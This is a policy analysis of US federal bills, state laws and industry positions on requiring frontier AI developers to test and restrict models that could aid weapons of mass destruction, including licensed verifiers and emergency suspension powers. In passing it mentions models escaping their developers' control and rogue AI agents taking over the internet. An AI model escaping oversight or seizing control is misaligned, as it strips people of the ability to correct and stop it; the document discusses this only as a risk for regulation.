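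The European Commission can adjust the computing limit without a new law. The drafting experts recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### The federal government, Britain and China

No federal law requires an American company to test whether its models could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Under a 2026 executive order, developers can submit models for government testing before release, but a company that declines breaks no law. It is a federal crime to develop biological or chemical weapons or knowingly help others do so, but a company that sells a model to a stranger with a plausible research project would seldom know it was helping to make a weapon. The Commerce Department used export rules to suspend two Anthropic models in June, but those rules impose no general duty to test. Congress could create such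 a duty, and it could also override the state laws.

Britain has no statute on frontier models either, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. China has more binding rules. Companies must register many public generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment, but these checks focus on the content a service produces. A national safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and sets no binding capability threshold.

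## What would the bills in the US Congress fix in law?

Congress could fill the main gap in American law by requiring developers to test their models for weapons risks. By early December 2026 it had passed no such law, but several proposals were circulating. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Three senators are negotiating a separate bill, and Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft of its own. All three would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on how early it could act and whom it would have to convince.

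### From licences to emergency powers

Some earlier proposals would have required government involvement before every release. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme risks, by which they meant AI's help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The developer of a very large model would have needed a licence to release it, and the regulator would have considered only the safeguards against those four kinds of attack. The regulator could have allowed the release of a low-risk model with open weights and limited a riskier one to vetted customers. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) followed on December 19, 2024, but lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

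In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before their developers could sell them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could change that threshold only with a joint resolution of Congress. Another proposal would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before its release.

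The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without the government's permission, but the government could step in if the danger became urgent enough. The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June and then split up so that different committees could work on it. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

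Trahan has since started rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes is specific to weapons. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

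### What developers would have to do

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three groups. Each group has its own duties and those of the group above it in the table.

| Developer | Who counts | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
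| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

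A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a group. A laboratory that sells nothing would therefore have no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor, even if it spent $10 billion on a model. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a laboratory because it applies to developers of very large models with either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

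The House bill takes its framework and its minimum harm (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) from the state laws. But where those laws refer to "expert-level assistance", the House bill covers any assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon. That wording suits novel weapons, because designing a weapon is part of developing it and nobody has published a novel weapon's design.

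The bill would also give officials some say over the thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. Developers would still choose their own capability thresholds, but the Under Secretary could probably reject a threshold so high that it allows almost anything. No official in the three states has that power.

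Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and that the deadline for reporting is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Discovering that a model can help design a weapon would still not count as a reportable incident. The fine for breaking these rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

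The Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ limit but may not lower it. This restriction will probably become a problem, because the limit should come down as training methods improve. The bill also tells officials to take such improvements into account when they set the limit, which makes little sense if they can only raise it.

### Licensed verifiers

The most original part of the bill is a market in independent verification organisations, which would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough. The yearly auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while a verifier could find the framework inadequate even if the developer followed it perfectly.

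To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use and explain how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, if the verifier lost its independence from the industry, or if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected. Verifiers would see unredacted records and could question staff. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to get a bad verdict softened before the government saw it. If new evidence overturned an earlier verdict, they would have seven days to report that.

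Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, supports this design because Congress would not have to choose the tests. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He expects competing verifiers to improve their methods. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law.

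They are right not to fix test methods in law. Anthropic soon abandoned its fixed testing schedule, and a statute that named a virology benchmark in 2024 might now require developers to run it for no purpose.

It is less clear that competition would improve verification. The customers are the developers, who choose their verifier and have an incentive to pick a lenient one. The standard leaves room for leniency, since safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $5 billion. A verifier would approve the safeguards if it estimated the expected loss at $2 billion, but not if it estimated $20 billion. Careful experts could easily differ by that much when estimating the risk from novel weapons.

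Freedman also wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so their main penalty would be losing their licence. That may work for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to expose a careless verifier. An attack with a novel weapon may happen once or never, so a verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for ten years without anyone finding out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent, but it would have no outcomes to judge them by either. For weapons, officials would have to check verifiers another way, perhaps by giving them a model whose abilities government scientists had already assessed in secret. The bill allows the Under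 Secretary to order a repeat assessment, so this would not need a new law.

NetChoice, an industry trade group, raised the opposite objection, that the auditing rules in the June draft could expose developers' trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets developers impose narrowly tailored confidentiality rules on verifiers, which seems a reasonable answer.

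If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, but its verdict would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge it. The bill contains no fine for rejecting the recommendations. The Under Secretary could write regulations on when corrections become compulsory, and the force of the recommendations would depend largely on those regulations.

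The system would also start slowly, although the emergency power would be available immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July. Once the first suitable verifier got its licence, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire a verifier, so the first assessment might not arrive until late 2028 or even 2029.

### An emergency order, step by step

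The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
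2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before it does, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
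5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

This would have improved on the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order would have to state what would end it, which Anthropic could not learn from the Commerce Department's letter in June. It could also apply to particular users or uses, so the Secretary could block a model from helping strangers with virology without affecting its other customers. The Secretary would not need a rule about nationality.

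But under this bill, the Secretary or an official the Secretary appoints would run the hearing, and no court could review a provisional order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A suspension as short as the one in June would probably end before a judge could review it.

The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's answers, which is a sensible response to distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so a foreign laboratory that had copied the model on its own would not have to stop.

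Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to 10 years in prison. In return for these powers, no federal official, including the President, could use any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would prevent officials from repeating the June order on that ground, but not from citing a less urgent danger to national security, which it does not mention. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines might therefore have a reason to understate the danger.

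### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate negotiators are John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no bill text by September, when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised Reuters' reporting. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block some releases, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts, and the national laboratories are one option for hosting the tests. Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats.

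A duty of care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a court would usually apply it only after something had gone wrong. The power to block would therefore matter much more for preventing a catastrophe than the duty would.

Anthropic's draft became public through a Politico report on October 16. It would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in the House bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. That list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would apparently not cover a model that could design a new nerve agent. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. They would only have to register with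 the department, whereas the House bill would require them to get a licence.

The largest difference is that Commerce officials could not suspend a model themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that they would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do it, and that no other agency could act.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
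| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What allows a suspension | Imminent catastrophic risk, including from any CBRN or cyber weapon | A model judged unsafe | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | The government; its powers are still under discussion | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what proof | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not public | Not public |
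| Appeal | A hearing in the department; court review of final orders | Federal court | Not public |
| What expires | Orders, after 45 and 90 days; the Act does not | Not public | Not public |
| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |

Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier laboratories have done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He is clearly right about the provisions above, since Anthropic's draft covers fewer weapons, requires less vetting of evaluators and makes the government persuade a judge before it can act. Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge's approval, because it lost two models in June to an order that no judge had approved.

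Involving a judge still has some advantages. A judge has no relationship with AI companies to protect and does not answer to the President. Getting an order need not take long, because courts can issue temporary ones within a day or so. American workplace safety law has worked in a similar way since 1970. When inspectors find an imminent danger that an employer won't remove, the Secretary of Labor asks a federal court for an order.

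The harder problem is what the government would have to prove. The flagged model in the earlier invented example had a 47% chance of having the dangerous ability. If a Secretary suspended that model, a court reviewing the decision would probably uphold it as neither arbitrary nor unreasonable. But a judge who asked whether the model was more likely than not to have the ability would have to refuse the suspension. If the government only had to prove a serious risk, 47% might be more than enough.

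### Can "imminent" cover a weapon nobody has planned?

The hypothetical model X helps a funded team of trained biologists as much as a leading specialist would. If the government knows about this ability but knows of no team that intends to use it, the danger is serious but not imminent in the ordinary sense of the words.

The House bill, though, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk can be present even if no attack is imminent. If anyone can use X today, the risk exists today, so the Secretary could suspend X without knowing of any plot.

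The Supreme Court has read similar words in much the same way. In a 1996 case about a waste disposal law, it explained that a danger is imminent only if the threat exists now, even if people feel its effects later. Contaminated soil can qualify before anyone falls ill.

A developer would reply that this reading deprives "imminent" of any meaning. Nearly every catastrophic risk from a released model is present, so the Secretary could use an emergency power whenever the ordinary definition applied. Congress presumably added the word to narrow the power. The bill also allows the Secretary to skip the warning to the developer when the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for one, which suggests that the word concerns timing. Judges no longer defer to agencies about unclear statutes, so the meaning of "imminent" would remain unsettled until a court ruled on it, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

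The narrow reading works badly for novel weapons. Suppose X adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, or about 2,500 over the 90 days of a final order. But an attack on any particular day is extremely unlikely, so a rule based on when the harm will happen would let X stay on sale. By the time officials discovered a plot, the team might already have the design, and suspending the model would not take it away from them.

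Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent risk. If it does not define "imminent" as broadly as the House bill does, the government would find it harder to restrict X, because it would need to convince a judge that harm was about to happen. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, refers to unsafe models and does not require imminence, so it could cover X if the final text keeps that wording. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would test X before release, which would help only if it tested X with experts. An AI Safety Board would have 45 days to discover the ability. That would be a useful head start but too short for a new laboratory trial, because the experiments alone took eight weeks in the trial of beginners.

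The 2024 framework would have dealt with X most easily. Its regulator would have asked only whether the safeguards were sufficient, and could have limited X to vetted customers without finding that an attack was near. But every very large model would have had to wait for a licence, even though most are harmless.

Under the House bill, therefore, nobody would have a clear power to stop the release of X if a verifier found X's safeguards inadequate but did not think the risk imminent. Fathom supports the bill but would also like the government to have powers it can use earlier.

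Congress could close most of this gap by changing the definition. Under the workplace safety law, a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious harm before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. An equivalent rule for AI would cover cases where a catastrophe could become possible, or impossible to prevent, before the verifier and the developer had finished their normal exchange. X would qualify if the developer was about to publish its weights, but might not if the developer ran it on its own computers and had agreed to restrict it within a month.

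### What would happen to state law

The sponsors want one national standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they mean to displace. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. A state might argue that the word "new" protects obligations already in law.

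Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill's June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state law. That draft would have barred all state regulation of how developers build models. The bar and the federal duties on transparency and audits would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill overrides a narrower set of state laws, but permanently.

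The July text leaves a gap that matters for weapons, because its federal duties apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while its limit on the states applies to developers of any AI model. A state therefore could not require the maker of a genome model such as Evo 2 to publish its assessment of catastrophic risks or submit to an audit, and the federal government would not require it either.

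The override would also start too early. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. For most of that year, neither California nor the federal government could hold a developer to a safety framework. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal duties apply.

Some state powers would survive. The bill would stop states from requiring disclosure, audits and incident reports, but a state could arguably still forbid the release of a dangerous model. New York removed that rule from the RAISE Act. It would be odd for a state to be able to ban a model but not require a report on it. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, which would help because the July text contains none, though Anthropic's draft does.

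Trahan's rewrite would deal with much of this by overriding only weaker state laws. But developers would have to follow the strictest state law on each point, and they might not know which law is stricter when two laws take different approaches. For example, Illinois requires an auditor to check compliance, while New York requires no audit but lets its officials write further reporting rules.

### Which procedures are worth fixing now?

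A procedure is a good candidate for statute if it is cheap, if it would remain useful under very different estimates of the danger, and if Congress could undo it without much damage. Some of the bills' provisions meet these criteria well, and others meet them poorly.

| Procedure | Cost of fixing it now | How hard to undo | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of incidents and test results | Low | Easy | Fix now, and add the crossing of a weapons threshold |
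| Outside assessment of safeguards | Moderate | Moderate, as an industry will grow up around it | Fix the duty and the access |
| Particular tests or passing scores | High, because tests go out of date | Slow | Leave to an agency, with published reasons |
| Power to suspend a model | Low until somebody misuses it | Each order expires | Fix now, with earlier review by a judge |
| "Imminent" as the only ground | High if courts read it narrowly | Needs a new law | Redefine |
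| Computing limit that can only rise | Low now, higher each year | Needs a new law | Let officials lower it too |
| Permanent override of state law | High if the federal rules prove weak | Needs a new law | Override weaker laws only, or add an expiry date |

Reporting is the easiest requirement to justify putting in law. Developers already run the tests and write up the results, so even people who think novel weapons are a remote worry have little reason to object to giving the government a copy. The bills should go slightly further and require a developer that finds its model has crossed a weapons threshold to tell the Commerce Department confidentially within days, whether or not it plans to release the model. No state law currently requires this, and neither does the July bill, although its quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might eventually reveal that a model had crossed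 the threshold.

Outside assessment costs more, but the bigger problem is a shortage of experts. Few people understand both frontier models and weapons biology, and any who work for a verifier are unavailable to a developer's safety team or a government laboratory. This shortage is a reason to begin with the few very large developers, as the House bill does, and to let the national laboratories do the weapons part of the work. The bill may already permit the latter, since a verifier can subcontract specialised parts of an assessment.

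Of the bill's provisions, accelerationists have most reason to fear the power to suspend a model. A Secretary could use it to punish a company the administration dislikes, and 45 days without access to a court is a long time for a business whose product might be out of date in a year. Letting a developer go to a judge within, say, ten days would reduce that danger and still allow the government to act at once. The case for the power is nevertheless strong, because the June suspension showed that without this bill officials will use whatever law is available, and the bill would at least make them give reasons.

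The last three rows of the table list clauses that restrict what a later government can do. Accepting them does almost no harm today, so negotiators may concede them without much thought. But each would be hardest to fix in the cases where it mattered: a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, a capable one with no known attacker, or a federal regime that had stopped working while the states had no authority to replace it. Someone who wants to keep the rules open to revision should dislike these clauses as much as a safety advocate does, because they also make later changes harder.

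## How have safety advocates and accelerationists shaped the proposals?

Many clauses in these bills began as demands or objections in an older dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists. The two camps disagree less about novel weapons than their public quarrels suggest, because some leading opponents of regulation accept that AI might help design such weapons. Opponents have mostly succeeded in making proposals narrower or voluntary, and have seldom persuaded anyone that the danger is imaginary.

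### What each side argues about novel weapons

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, makes the best argument for acting early. He thinks people should ask what AI will be able to do by the time society has a good defence against engineered diseases, rather than what it can do today or even next year. He also thinks defence is harder in biology than in computing, because engineers can repair software but nobody understands the human body well enough to make it secure.

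Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, makes the case more cautiously. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes his reaction to the five cases of possible misuse that Anthropic published in September. Esvelt did not consider them evidence of an imminent attack, but he worries about the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, medical supply chains that depend on foreign raw materials, and falling public trust in the agencies that would respond to an outbreak. A law that applies only to imminent threats would not address this situation.

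On the other side, the most influential voice is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In May 2025, Sacks cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as an example of a legitimate concern turned into a headline. He said people were exaggerating AI risks in general "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He also argues that American restraint would help China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

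Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has hoped for an agreement in which both countries ban using AI to develop biological weapons. *Silly* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, objects that nobody could detect a violation, because AI development leaves no trace like that of a nuclear test. The objection is fair, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids such weapons, has the same weakness.

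Accelerationists also point to earlier false alarms. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. That model now looks primitive. A poor forecast about spam is only weak evidence against warnings about biology, but it is a good reason to ask the people giving those warnings for data as well as credentials.

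The biological evidence supports a better argument. Beginners gained little from AI in the largest laboratory trial, and nobody has published a comparable trial with experts. Yet broad safeguards kept most outside biologists from using Anthropic's best models for their research through the summer of 2026. Those biologists have already lost a research tool to safeguards against an attack that is still a forecast.

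### California's first attempt

The argument over binding rules became serious in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued those that failed to do so.

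Critics won changes to the bill before it reached the governor. Anthropic objected to creating a new state agency and to penalizing developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. In August 2024, Wiener dropped the agency and limited those penalties. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other companies still opposed it. Meta argued that it would punish developers for disasters caused by other people's use of their models and discourage them from releasing open models, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*.

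Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". That describes the problem with biological design tools well. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

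Wiener replied that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued against regulating risky uses instead of development, because once a developer has carelessly built a dangerous system, nobody will be able to enforce limits on how people use it. His point is strongest for models with published weights, because a company that runs a model itself can still block uses and vet customers.

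After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener built much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The new law doesn't impose a duty of care or require developers to be able to turn a model off, so the objections to liability and strict standards had a large effect.

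Governor Newsom's warning about specialised models had almost no influence on SB 53. The law kept the computing threshold from the earlier bill, SB 1047, and still leaves out the makers of biological design tools.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. It cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit.

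Computing limits are also harder to apply than they look. A legislature would have to decide whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data, or computation wasted when a training run fails and restarts. Companies could exploit any ambiguity to keep a model just under the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead identify companies by something like their yearly spending on AI research. Regulators could then look at everything a company does, including how it protects its secrets and guards against disloyal employees. They leave open how strict the duties should be. They think the main task for now is to help the public and government learn how large the risks are, which makes their proposal compatible with quite different views of the danger.

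Later laws and bills have moved partly in this direction. The states use revenue as well as computing power, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft add a company's spending on AI. It is unclear whether their drafters took the idea from Ball and Ramakrishnan. All of these proposals set aside specialised systems, a limitation the two scholars openly accept. A university laboratory could build a dangerous biological tool without spending enough to count as a large developer.

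### Where the Trump administration accepts the danger

Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists Sacks as one of its three authors, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Most of the plan is about winning a race for AI dominance. But in a passage that Bullock welcomed, it also warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

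The plan assigns CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to test frontier models for such risks alongside national security agencies. Hopkins (2025), in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, supports this but wants the centre to concentrate on dangers that could lead to a pandemic, because dozens of tests for lesser harms would be expensive and could distract from the worst ones. She also recommends that the centre offer tests to the makers of a very small number of biological models, chosen partly by their training data. This would answer Newsom's objection without imposing duties on hundreds of harmless academic projects.

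On biosecurity, the plan calls for requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also proposes a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) had found no public sign of the new enforcement or the information sharing, though it acknowledged that some work might be secret. The administration announced the enforcement in November, in its policy on DNA orders.

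To prevent biological attacks, the administration imposed binding rules on laboratories that receive federal money but not on AI developers. Its wish to protect a favoured industry explains this choice better than doubts about the danger do.

### How 90 days became 30

The clearest case of an objection changing a proposal came in the spring of 2026. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review the most advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (quoted in Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

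The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, and Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites an adviser who said the delay followed pushback from industry figures, including Sacks.

The loss of 60 days matters for weapons because a laboratory trial as long as the one with beginners would have fitted into the original period but not the new one. The drafters may not have considered such trials, because the order focuses on cybersecurity, where testers can get results faster.

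Safety advocates also gained something. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the order and the national security memorandum that followed it as a more cautious turn by an administration that had begun by removing its predecessor's AI rules. A year earlier, the administration would have been unlikely to adopt even a voluntary review.

### The coalition letter and the White House accord

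In September, pressure for binding rules grew quickly. Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman broadly supported him. He warned that groups of rogue AI agents could take over the internet, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. His call made it harder for opponents of regulation to claim they spoke for the whole industry, but the president still rejected stronger guardrails.

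On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories also want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. They include Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

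The letter relies on the summer's hacking incidents and never mentions biological weapons. That may have helped the coalition grow, since its members did not have to agree about what AI can do in a laboratory. It also means that political support for weapons rules rests largely on concern about hacking. A bill designed around hacking may fit weapons badly, and the requirement that a risk be "imminent" is a possible example.

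Thirteen days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangers including biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee ensure that problems are fixed. The accord has no penalties. It leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, so a company could comply without testing whether its model helps experts design a weapon.

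Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The administration and the coalition therefore both endorse outside audits but disagree about whether a company may refuse one. The accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may make sense. Because the companies signed it, they will find it awkward to argue that independent audits are unworkable.

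### Are the large laboratories writing rules for themselves?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it is trying to shape regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026, he attacked a proposed body that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. The Blaze adds that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can.

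Amodei answered the accusation in October 2025. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller developers. This is a good reply to the claim about start-ups. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt small companies from its main duties.

It is less convincing as a reply to the narrower charge that Anthropic favours rules which would hurt its closest rivals more than itself. The company already runs many of the tests that a law might require. The Wilson Center also calls it "an ardent opponent" of open-source AI and notes that Nvidia and other American companies have formed an alliance in response. Strict limits on publishing weights would burden those companies without affecting Anthropic's business.

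People who would gain from a rule can still be right about the danger, and the rule's opponents have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and Marc Andreessen, who funds campaigns against strict rules, invests in AI companies. The best way to judge a clause is to ask who would gain from it and whether it would still be worth having if they didn't. A duty to report dangerous abilities easily passes this test, but a complete ban on open weights would need much stronger evidence.

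Fear of regulatory capture can also be a reason for stricter regulation. The coalition wants the government to set standards because its members do not trust companies, including Anthropic, to write their own.

### Proposals that start outside the AI laboratory

Some people take the biological danger very seriously but put little effort into restricting models. Smith calls it the most important issue facing humanity, yet none of the six defences he proposes in Noahpinion would limit AI developers. He wants to control the machines that make DNA, use AI to monitor every biology laboratory in the world, and look for pathogens in air and water. He also proposes cleaner indoor air, research on protecting the human body, and teams ready to produce vaccines and drugs quickly.

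Most of these would help against natural outbreaks even if no one ever built a novel weapon. Monitoring every laboratory is much harder to accept. Smith wants the US government and large AI companies to do it without waiting for other countries, which would give them extraordinary knowledge of other people's research.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, started from enthusiasm for technology and reached a similar position. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technologies that protect people faster than those that help attackers. His examples include air filtration and early detection of disease. In 2025 he also suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by at least 90% for a year or two as a last resort.

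Defensive acceleration is hard to apply in biology because defensive technologies are hard to separate from offensive ones. A better model of how viruses evade immunity could help both a vaccine designer and an attacker, and a funder cannot speed up only one of them. Air filters avoid this problem because they are of little use to an attacker.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the AI debate pays too much attention to extinction and to machines with their own aims, and too little to people misusing the technology. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, claim no expertise in AI. They want analysts to trace the actual steps that could lead to a catastrophe, and expect this to reveal remedies that are less sweeping and "much closer at hand".

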